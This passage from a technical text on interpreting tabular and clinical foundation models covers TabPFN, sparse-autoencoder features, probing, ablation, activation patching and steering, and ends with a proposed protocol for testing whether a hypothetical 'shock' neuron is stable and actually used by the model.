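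The number of features in the dictionary also affects what they seem to mean. Suppose 100 patients are in shock, 30 of them because of a failing heart. A small dictionary might have one feature active for all 100. A larger one might add a feature for cardiogenic shock, allowing it to reconstruct those 30 patients more accurately. This is called feature splitting.

If only a few features can be active at once, the general shock feature may then become inactive for the 30 patients, since the new feature already describes them. Researchers call this feature absorption. The model's activations haven't changed, but the general feature now covers 70% of the patients with shock instead of 100%, and this odd exception makes it harder to name.

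Nested dictionaries are an attempt to keep both the general feature and the specific one. Training requires the first few features to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a longer list that includes them, and so on:

L = Σ over m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from only the first m features, for example with m = 64, 256 and 1,024. The early features have to stay general because no specific ones are available to help them. Later features can add detail.

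In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied nested dictionaries to the embeddings of three foundation models, one each for abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They obtained 4,285 features from 14,652 patients, of which 3,315 came from the reports, 627 from the laboratory results and only 343 from the scans. The reports are short summaries of the scans, so the scans must contain at least as much detail. The scans' lower count presumably comes from the models that produced the embeddings, or from the autoencoders.

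A nested dictionary orders features from broad to specific, but the order alone doesn't link each specific feature to a broader one. Training would also encourage this order on almost any data, so the order is weak evidence that the original model is organised as a hierarchy. Glyph's kidney features show how untidy the result can be. The feature named "azotemia" (a build-up of waste products in the blood) was associated with 76 of 141 future diagnoses, in every disease group. The feature named "impaired renal function", which many readers would take for a near-synonym, was associated with only seven, all related to the kidneys. Protein loss in urine, a standard measure of kidney disease, had no feature of its own, and its most extreme values were spread over several features for low blood albumin.

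### Building the description into the feature

Some autoencoders restrict what a feature can be so that it is easier to describe. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, worked with models that predict outcomes from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Each of their 1,280 features has a short list of variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, and up to four periods during which it can be active. They call these periods islands. The weight of hour t in an island is

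g(t) = exp[ −(t − μ)² / (2σ²) ]

where μ is the centre and σ the width. With a centre at hour 12 and a width of 3 hours, the weight is 1 at hour 12, 0.61 at hour 15 and practically zero at hour 24. The feature might then describe a fall in blood pressure with rising lactate around the middle of the first day, which is closer to how a doctor would tell the story than a score for each separate measurement.

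Yeo and colleagues had a language model name each feature based on the patients in whom it was most active. Four clinicians judged the dictionary clinically plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40, presumably out of 5. But the training rewards features whose variables belong to one clinical system, such as the kidneys or the heart. This reward partly explains any resemblance between the dictionary and a list of organ systems, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the underlying model represents patients by organ system.

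Ordinary tables have no time axis, but their columns have names, which makes rules possible. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, train a small neural network on one table, add a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer and predict the target from the learned features. The decoder and the final layer are both linear, so they can merge them into a single set of weights,

W′ = W Mᵀ

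where Mᵀ is the decoder and W the final layer. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the features. On the Adult income data, the average F-score over the two classes was 0.795. The network without the autoencoder reached 0.796 and XGBoost 0.815.

To name a feature, the method collects the rows where it is most active and uses a program called Skope-rules to search for short conditions that separate these rows from the others. It requires a precision of 1.0, so a rule should include no rows outside the set. Of the rules that qualify, it keeps the one that covers the most rows in the set.

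| Feature | Rule | Rows in the set | Rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Capital gain above 34,569 | 212 | 153 |
| 8 | Not married, at most 34, education level below 12 | 11,634 | 6,517 |
| 9 | Not married, at most 37, education level below 12 | 11,968 | 7,271 |
| 63 | Female, at most 18, at most 24 hours of work a week | 978 | 236 |

The rule for feature 63 sounds like a clear concept, teenage girls with part-time jobs, but it leaves out three quarters of the rows where the feature is most active. Features 8 and 9 have almost the same rule, which may be a case of feature splitting. Feature 3 restates a column. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, an earlier version of the work, noted that several rules were redundant.

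Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable. That seems too strong, because the program finds no rule for some features that still contribute to the prediction, and a prediction on the Adult data involves about 29 active features on average. They also try five cut-offs for "most active" and keep the one at which the program finds rules for the most features, which favours naming more features over naming them accurately.

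### Five names for one feature

Different methods can easily give the same feature different names. Suppose an autoencoder trained on TabPFN's activations for 10,000 emergency visits has a feature that is active in 400 of those visits.

The quickest way to name a feature is to look at the rows where it is most active, but those rows may not be typical. If nine of the top ten patients were in shock, "shock" would seem the obvious name, even though the other 390 visits where the feature is active might be mostly dehydrated patients with a slightly fast pulse. FlatASCEND's feature 2187 has this problem, since high troponin accounts for only 30% of its activations. Looking at some rows from the middle and bottom of the activation range would help.

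A program can describe a feature with a rule over columns, such as "systolic pressure below 95 and arrival by ambulance". The rule covers the whole set, and anyone can check it. When columns are correlated, though, the program may pick arrival by ambulance when the feature follows age. TabPFN adds another difficulty because a feature could track how closely a patient resembles certain context rows, which no short condition on the patient's own columns would describe well.

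Language models can describe a feature from examples. Peng and colleagues explain that researchers usually give the language model some items with high values of the feature and some with low values, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then test the description by having a language model label new items using only that description, and checking whether the labels agree with the feature. This test is important because a language model can write a plausible name for almost any group of sick patients. Clinicians' ratings of plausibility don't replace the test, since a name can make medical sense and still be wrong about when the feature is active. The choice of low-value items matters as much here as the choice of control group does for a concept activation vector. Holland and colleagues suggest comparing each feature with neighbouring features, and with similar patients in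 whom it is inactive.

Enrichment tests check whether a known category is more common among a feature's top items than in the data as a whole. Suppose 2% of all visits have the code R57 (shock), and 12 of the feature's top 100 visits do. We would expect two by chance, and the probability of 12 or more is about one in a million. The feature is enriched for shock, yet 88 of its top 100 visits don't have the code. With hundreds of codes to test, most features that track severe illness will be enriched for something.

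Biologists often use these tests, and one of their results shows why a baseline is necessary. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, about 64% of the features learned by the autoencoder had a significant match in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, compared with about 34% of the raw activations. About a third of ordinary neurons would therefore have received a name too.

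Researchers can also match the feature with diagnosis groups in one half of the patients and check the match in the other half. This makes it much less likely that the best match among many names is due to chance. The method doesn't separate diagnoses that occur in the same patients, and it can only return names on the list. If the feature stands for something new, the method will return the closest listed diagnosis, perhaps with a fairly good score.

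All these methods describe which patients a feature is active in. *A framework to extract and interpret biological concepts* instead examines what changes the feature. It alters the activity of genes in scGPT's input, finds which genes contribute to a learned feature, and interprets the feature using those genes' descriptions. For the emergency table, someone could raise a patient's blood pressure and see whether the feature switches off. This would distinguish a feature that depends on blood pressure from one that is only correlated with it, as long as the altered patients remain realistic.

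### Better than ICD, or badly named?

When a feature matches no ICD code, one plausible explanation is that the model has found a better way to group patients. ICD-10-CM places septic shock outside R57, the category for shock, so a feature that covered every patient in shock would match R57 poorly but be more useful for treating patients. A health-record model that treats codes as unrelated tokens also has to learn from patients' histories which codes belong together, so it is unlikely to arrive at the official hierarchy.

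But a different grouping isn't necessarily better. When Thukral and colleagues gave such models the ICD hierarchy, their predictions usually improved, so the hierarchy must have contained useful information that the models had not learned, or had not learned well enough, from their data.

Glyph offers the best evidence for the more optimistic explanation. Holland and colleagues compared its features with phecodes as predictors of future disease. Of the associations they found with Glyph's features, 69.3% replicated in new patients at the same site and 74.3% at a second site, compared with 49.1% and 63.9% for phecodes. Glyph's associations were also typically stronger, although phecodes produced a larger number of significant associations.

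The two sides of this comparison differ in their data as well as their grouping. Glyph's features come from scans and laboratory values, while a phecode only records whether someone entered a diagnosis. A graded measure of liver damage should predict liver disease better than a yes-or-no code, even if both refer to the same condition. To test the grouping alone, researchers would have to give both sides the same information. For example, they could train a model only on diagnosis codes and compare its learned features with groups of those same codes.

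One of Glyph's features, imaging feature I87 (not an ICD code), is hard to fit under either explanation. It was associated with 96 of the 141 future diagnoses, and 93 of these associations were replicated at the second site. When the analysis adjusted for other features and for factors such as age and smoking, 52 remained. The feature was correlated with earlier gallbladder removal, but this did not explain the associations. Holland and colleagues call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" (one involving the liver and bile ducts) and suggest that the scan model may have learned a sign of disease that radiologists don't yet recognise.

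I87 clearly measures something real, since a chance result would not replicate so well at another hospital, but it is less certain that it measures only one thing. Some of Glyph's features could only be described as a combination of distinct findings, and Holland and colleagues could not tell whether the model had mixed the findings, the autoencoder had failed to separate them, or they occur in the same patients. I87 was linked to two thirds of the diagnoses tested, so it could well be a mixture of several signs of poor health.

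A poor name or an accident of the dictionary currently seems the more likely explanation for a typical unmatched feature, because both are common and neither requires a medical discovery. A discovery would be more credible if the feature reappeared in autoencoders trained from other random starts, and if the naming method could recover concepts known to be in the model, such as the patient's age. The feature should also predict something that no ICD code or combination of codes predicts equally well. Doctors given only the written description should be able to pick out the right patients from records they have not seen before.

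## Testing whether a concept carries over and whether the model uses it

Calling neuron 113 a neuron for congenital conditions usually implies that it would still respond to those conditions if TabPFN received other context rows or another hospital's table, and that TabPFN relies on it to make predictions. A score from one table can't establish either claim.

Knauer and Rodner's results give a reason to doubt that a concept carries over, because a different neuron scored highest in each of their four prediction tasks. The top neuron for transfer to intensive care was neuron 113, but the top neuron for the nearly identical combined outcome was neuron 62 in layer 1. This is only a hint, because neuron 113 may still have matched congenital conditions in the combined task with a lower score. Properly testing whether the concept carries over requires refitting the model, and testing whether the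 model uses it requires changing the neuron's activation.

### Probes within one fit and across fits

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta and colleagues tested whether an encoding survives a new fit. They gave TabPFN v2 tables with the target

z = αx + βy

and tried to read the coefficients α and β from its activations. In one set-up, every pair of coefficients had its own table and its own fit. They joined one layer's activations for all the rows into a single long vector per fit and trained a probe on these vectors. The probe did badly even on the fits used to train it.

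They then merged the tables into one and added a column u that identified each row's pair of coefficients, so a single fit covered all the pairs. This time the probe received the activations of one row, excluding those at the position for u. It recovered the coefficients well on both training and test rows. R² rose sharply at layer 6 and dropped at the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that each fit encodes the coefficients differently. They also suspect that the successful probe identified which pair a row belonged to instead of reading the coefficients. If the same pairs occur in the probe's training and test rows, it could learn to match one pattern to α = 2 and another to α = 5. Keeping some pairs out of the probe's training rows would test this.

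The failure across fits may have other causes. TabPFN normally divides a numerical target by its spread over the context rows. A table with α = 1 and β = 2 then gives the network the same input as one with α = 2 and β = 4, so no probe could tell them apart. In the merged table, all pairs share one rescaling, so the difference remains. With 100 rows and three positions per row, each long vector would have 57,600 entries, and a linear probe with so many inputs can usually fit its training examples perfectly. A poor training score therefore suggests that there was also a problem in training the probe.

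Other quantities were easier to read within one fit. For z = a·b + c, a linear probe could read the final answer and the inputs a, b and c from the target position at layer 5, so attention had evidently copied the inputs there. Gupta and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to the intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens. Its predictions converged on the right answer only around layer 8. For about three layers, then, a trained probe could decode the answer from the activations but the model's output layer could not.

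### What could keep its place

Because TabPFN learns in context, the encoding of a particular disease is likely to move to different coordinates when the context changes. Its synthetic pretraining data included no diseases, so nothing in pretraining favored a dedicated coordinate for congenital conditions. The network could have learned a dedicated coordinate for a property that matters in every table, such as how noisy the target is or how quickly it changes along a column.

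In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a similar property, frequency, which is how rapidly the target rises and falls as the input increases. Prior-data fitted networks are transformers trained on synthetic datasets to predict in context, and they include TabPFN. The researchers gave several such networks sine waves, each in a separate context, and probed the last layer's activations for frequency, after averaging them over the points to be predicted.

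For TabPFN-2.5, one linear probe recovered the frequency across all these contexts with an R² of 0.993. The R² was at least as high for TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabSwift, another tabular model. Sharma and colleagues also trained small networks only on tables generated by decision trees, which contain no waves. The R² for these networks was 0.09 before training and 0.95 after.

So an encoding can carry over between fits, at least for a property that matters in most tables. Frequency is also unchanged when the target is rescaled, unlike the size of a coefficient. A diagnosis is specific to certain tables, but a neuron could respond to a general property that happens to match it. For example, a neuron that responds to unusual rows might pick out congenital conditions in one hospital's data and data-entry errors in another's.

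### What to vary

A stability check repeats the scoring of a neuron under conditions that shouldn't change its meaning.

| Vary | How | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Context rows | Draw other patients from the same hospital | Every activation depends on them |
| Column order | Shuffle the 64 columns | TabPFN v2 groups neighbouring columns and marks their positions |
| Random seed | Refit the same table | The vectors that mark the columns can change |
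| Prediction task | Replace intensive care with hospital admission | The target position prepares a different answer |
| Model version | Repeat the whole search | Separately trained networks have unrelated neuron numbers |

Biloš and colleagues found that shuffling the columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. When they set the weights that mark column positions in TabPFN v2 to zero, the model gave the same predictions after they reordered the pairs of columns or swapped the two columns in a pair, and its accuracy on their benchmark didn't change. Splitting the columns into different pairs would still change the input.

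Mutual information is the wrong score for this check because it doesn't distinguish positive from negative associations. If a neuron were high for patients in shock in one fit and equally low for them in the next, its mutual information would stay the same. Its AUC would change, for example from 0.70 to 0.30.

Coordinate 113 of TabPFN-3 has no connection with coordinate 113 of the older model, so a researcher can only test whether some neuron in the new model matches the same diagnosis. *ConceptTracer* doesn't settle this question, because it changed the scoring method along with the model.

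### Removing, replacing and adding activations

Even a stable neuron may have no effect on the prediction. Researchers can test for this in three ways, all of which change activations during a run. Suppose TabPFN gives the invented 71-year-old woman a 70% risk of needing intensive care.

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the network up to the neuron's layer, removes the neuron's information, then runs the remaining layers and records the new prediction. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average over many patients is usually safer than setting it to zero, because the activation may never be zero in normal use.

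Activation patching uses two runs. The clean run uses the woman's real row. The corrupted run uses the same row with a normal blood pressure, and the predicted risk falls to 30%. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run but inserts the neuron's activation from the clean run. If the risk rises to 38%, the neuron has restored a fifth of the difference:

restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20

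Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of copying them from another run. The direction δ can be a concept activation vector, and the changed activations are

h′ = h + sδ

where s is the strength. If the direction stands for shock and the model uses it, a larger s should raise the predicted risk of patients who aren't in shock. The gradient-based sensitivity used with concept activation vectors estimates the effect of a tiny step in such a direction, whereas steering takes a step of realistic size.

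With TabPFN, the researcher also has to decide which rows' activations to change. Changing the context rows' activations can affect the prediction for every new patient. To support a claim about how the model makes its prediction for one patient, the researcher should change only that patient's activations.

### Attention heads in TabPFN-2.5

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* applied these interventions to attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. Its first author, Atharva Gupta, is a different person from Aviral Gupta, who led the probing study. The experiments used the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer has three heads for attention between the columns of a row. Atharva Gupta and colleagues describe their work as the first causal study of this kind on a tabular foundation model.

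They generated two tables. The target was a·b + c in one and the square of the sum of 50 columns in the other. They then removed one head at a time and measured how much the prediction changed, in standard deviations. The results table gives each head's largest effect and the layer where it occurred.

| Head | a·b + c | Squared sum of 50 columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
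| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

Head 2 mattered most for both targets, but its effect peaked in the first layer for the first target and near the end of the model for the second. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute this shift to the greater complexity of the second task. However, removing head 2 at layer 0 still had an effect of 0.066 on that task, so the head seems to have kept its early role and added a late one. With only two invented tables, it is hard to know how general either role is.

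For a·b + c, the layer where head 2 mattered most also depended on the intervention. Removing it did the most damage at layer 0, while patching it restored the most at layer 6. At layer 0, head 0's attention was as concentrated on a few positions as head 2's, yet removing head 0 made almost no difference. A neuron search could likewise find highly selective neurons that the model doesn't need.

When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the activations of a layer with those from the clean run, the prediction recovered almost completely at every layer. Full recovery is guaranteed because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. The result therefore only confirms that the intervention works, although Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign that the information is widely distributed.

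They also report that removing the part of the row that held c changed the prediction by only 1%, even though c contributes as much variation to the target as a·b does. But they say that TabPFN's preprocessing expands the three columns to seven and groups these in threes, so no part of the row could have held c alone. The part they removed may have held only a technical column that the preprocessing adds. Anyone patching the "blood-pressure cell" should first check which columns it contains.

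### A steering direction with no effect

Gupta and colleagues also tried to steer TabPFN-2.5 towards multiplication. They ran rows through the model with each row's real value of b, then with b set to 0, which reduces a·b + c to c. They used the average difference in activations after layer 0 as the steering direction. They computed it from 512 rows, chose the strength on another 256 and tested the steering on 256 more.

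The intervention improved the error on the test rows by 0.0%, and the predictions hardly changed at any strength up to 10. Random directions had equally little effect. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning. In language models, some attention heads produce a compact vector for the current task, which researchers can extract and insert into another run. TabPFN works out the task from the context rows each time, so they argue that it has no such vector to extract.

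That may be right, but the choice of task could also explain the result. In their data, b was negative as often as positive. Changing b from 1.5 to 0 should shift the activations in roughly the opposite direction to changing it from −1.5 to 0, so the differences largely cancel in the average. Averaging did shrink them about 300-fold, so even at strength 10 the added vector was about 30 times smaller than the typical difference for a single row. We expect a vector that small to have little effect, whatever its direction.

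Patients in shock mostly have low blood pressure, so their differences from other patients shouldn't cancel this way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about steering towards a diagnosis, and Gupta and colleagues call their findings preliminary. *ConceptTracer* suggests steering as a future way to weaken neurons linked to bias. Relying on it would first require finding a direction that works on rows not used to compute it.

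### Patching the shape of a target

Sharma and colleagues had more success with patching. They ran two waves, A and B, through a network, replaced some of A's activations with B's and measured how far the prediction moved:

causal effect = 1 − MSE(patched, B) / MSE(A, B)

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions. The effect is 0 if the network still predicts wave A and 1 if it predicts wave B.

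They split the activations into 192 orthogonal directions, ranked these by their correlation with frequency, and patched groups of them rather than single neurons. In a six-layer network trained on decision trees, patching the top 16 directions had an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 least correlated with frequency. TabPFN-2.5 behaved similarly, and patching random directions had much effect only when there were more than 100 of them.

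This is good evidence that the networks use the top directions, but weaker evidence that they use them only for frequency. A prediction can match wave B point by point only if its peaks are in the right places, so the directions presumably also carry information about position.

Sharma and colleagues used a simpler test on real tables, which have no known frequency. They had TabPFN-2.5 predict the same rows twice, each time with context rows from a different dataset, and patched activations from one run into the other. They chose the 64 of 192 directions along which the activations varied most, using no other criterion. Halfway through the network, patching these 64 produced 85–95% of the effect of patching all 192 in seven of eight pairs of datasets, and 59% in the eighth. Patching 64 random directions produced 6–35% of the effect, and patching the 64 with the least variation produced at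 most 2%. Sharma and colleagues point out that this result shows which directions carry the context's effect but does not identify a concept.

Between 24 and 64 directions were needed to carry half the effect, so a single neuron is unlikely to carry much of it. The result also suggests a quick first check, which is to see whether a neuron's activation lies mostly along the directions with little variation. If it does, patching the neuron will probably do nothing.

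### Predicting by resemblance

Biloš and colleagues, who work at Morgan Stanley, looked for a simple rule that would reproduce each model's predictions. For TabPFN v2, that rule is the attention-weighted vote mentioned earlier,

p(c) = Σ wᵢ [yᵢ = c]

where wᵢ is the attention that the new row gives to context row i, and the bracket is 1 if that row belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Suppose a new patient gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two earlier patients who went to intensive care and 0.2 to one who didn't. The predicted risk is 80%.

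The weights come from the tenth of 12 layers (layer 9, counting from 0). The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. When Biloš and colleagues forced the new row to attend equally to all context rows in that layer, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common class.

TabICLv2 seems to work differently. Its predictions resemble those of a rule that averages the final activations of each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. The table compares both rules on 49 datasets. It also includes a third model, Mitra, which looks more like TabPFN.

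| Model | Accuracy | With the vote | With the nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 |

Biloš and colleagues present these rules as descriptions of the models' behavior, not complete accounts of their internal workings. The vote loses five points on TabPFN v2, and its correlation with the model's probabilities falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten, so other steps contribute too.

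A model that predicts by comparing similar rows doesn't need a neuron for shock. Patients in shock tend to have similar blood pressure, pulse and breathing. That similarity alone could make their rows attend to each other and have similar activations. A probe of the whole layer would then find shock easily. A single neuron might also score well, just because its values happen to be higher or lower for these patients than for others. Those values could change with different context rows.

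The model still has to compute the resemblance between patients before the vote, and concept neurons in earlier layers could contribute to that. The distances between rows one layer earlier accounted for about half the variation in the attention weights (R² of 0.48). A neuron that separates shock from other severe illness could help the model compare patients. If so, changing it should shift attention away from earlier patients in shock.

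Neuron 113 is in the last layer, followed only by a small output network whose weights are the same for every table. If the neuron affects the prediction, it probably does so in much the same way for patients and for loans, although the effect could depend on the other 191 coordinates. A similar effect across tables would fit a signal like "evidence for class 1" much better than "congenital condition". Among patients with congenital conditions, the columns most closely related to the neuron were intensive-care admissions in the past year, heart rate and hypothyroidism. At least two of these are plausible predictors of intensive care, so neuron 113 seems more likely to represent part of the prediction than a diagnosis.

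This argument doesn't apply to TabPFN-3. According to Gong and colleagues, its output stage is a form of attention that compares the new row's final vector with those of the labelled rows and combines their labels. A last-layer neuron in TabPFN-3 can therefore still affect which earlier patients count as similar.

### Where information appears

Studies of whole layers help in choosing where to intervene, but their results seem to conflict on how early TabPFN's answer can be decoded. Biloš and colleagues' probes of TabPFN v2 performed near chance until layer 9. Rezaei Balef and colleagues retrained the output stage separately for each layer and got good predictions from early layers in all six models they studied.

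The difference probably comes from how the probes were trained. Biloš and colleagues trained their probes on context rows, whose activations already contain the label, and tested them on rows to be predicted. A probe can learn to read that label and then fail on rows that have none.

Gong and colleagues found that early layers of TabPFN-3 also contain information about the class. With a separate readout for each layer, accuracy over 72 datasets was 82.2% at the third of 24 layers and 85.6% at the last. However, the classes separated mainly in the final layers. For 72% of rows, the predicted class stopped changing by the tenth layer, but the activations continued to change considerably. A neuron that only becomes active after the tenth layer can't have determined the predicted class for those rows, although it could still change the model's confidence.

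An ablated neuron could have been in use even if the final prediction doesn't change, because later layers may make up for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rezaei Balef and colleagues observed it when they skipped whole layers. They read the prediction after every layer, and it got worse immediately after the gap and then recovered. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one often did little.

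The layers overlap in what they do. In a small TabPFN-like model, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a single layer to run six times in a row, and it performed almost as well as six different layers. But the layers of an existing model aren't necessarily interchangeable. When Gong and colleagues repeated one layer of TabPFN-3 in place of the others, or shuffled the layers, accuracy fell on average.

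### A protocol for one shock neuron

The invented neuron from the beginning is in layer 8 of the 12-layer TabPFN and is more active for patients with the code R57 (shock). The model predicts transfer to intensive care. Layer 8 comes before the vote in the tenth layer, so the neuron could still influence which earlier patients count in that vote.

The researcher first writes down two claims. The stability claim is that the neuron's activation is higher for patients in shock than for equally ill patients who are not, regardless of which emergency patients serve as context rows. The use claim is that the model relies on this difference to predict intensive care. The test needs patients whose data were not used to find the neuron, say 300 in shock and 300 who are equally ill but not in shock.

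1. **Refit the model.** Draw new context rows 20 times and compute the neuron's AUC for the same 600 patients each time. Do the same with 20 column orders and 20 random seeds. An unrelated neuron would typically land within about 0.024 of 0.5, so a required AUC of 0.60 in at least 18 of each 20 fits is demanding but reasonable.

2. **Reverse the outcome.** Build a set of context rows in which most patients in shock stayed out of intensive care, switching labels if there are too few real cases. The predicted risk for new patients in shock should fall. A shock neuron should stay high for them, while a neuron that tracks risk should fall with the prediction.

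3. **Change the task and the hospital.** Predict hospital admission instead, then use another hospital's table with the same columns. If the neuron fails only at the other hospital, the researcher can still make a narrower claim about the Boston data.

4. **Patch the neuron.** Pair patients in shock with patients who aren't, within one fit, and choose pairs whose predicted risks differ by at least 10 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues found that restoration percentages become unstable when the two runs give nearly the same prediction. Suppose the risks are 62% and 30%. Giving the first patient the second one's activation for this neuron lowers the risk to 57%, and replacing the whole target vector in layer 8 lowers it to 46%. The neuron then accounts for 5 of the 16 points, or 31%. Repeat the swap with each of the other 191 neurons in the layer to see whether 5 points is unusual.

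5. **Follow the attention.** Add up the weight that the patient gives to earlier patients in shock in the tenth layer, before and after the swap. It should fall if the neuron helps the model find similar patients.

6. **Look for repair.** Read the prediction after each of layers 8 to 12, using a readout trained for that layer. A change that appears and then fades means that the model used the neuron but had a substitute.

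The stability claim fails if the neuron's AUC falls to about 0.5, or crosses to the other side of 0.5, when only the context rows change. It also fails if the neuron's activation tracks the predicted risk in step 2. If a different neuron matches shock in each fit, TabPFN may well represent shock, but not in a fixed neuron.

The use claim is refuted if swapping the whole vector clearly changes the prediction but swapping the neuron changes it no more than swapping a typical neuron does, both at the output and after every layer on the way there. If swapping the whole vector has no effect either, the test is inconclusive, because the information may be reaching the prediction through the blood-pressure cell instead.
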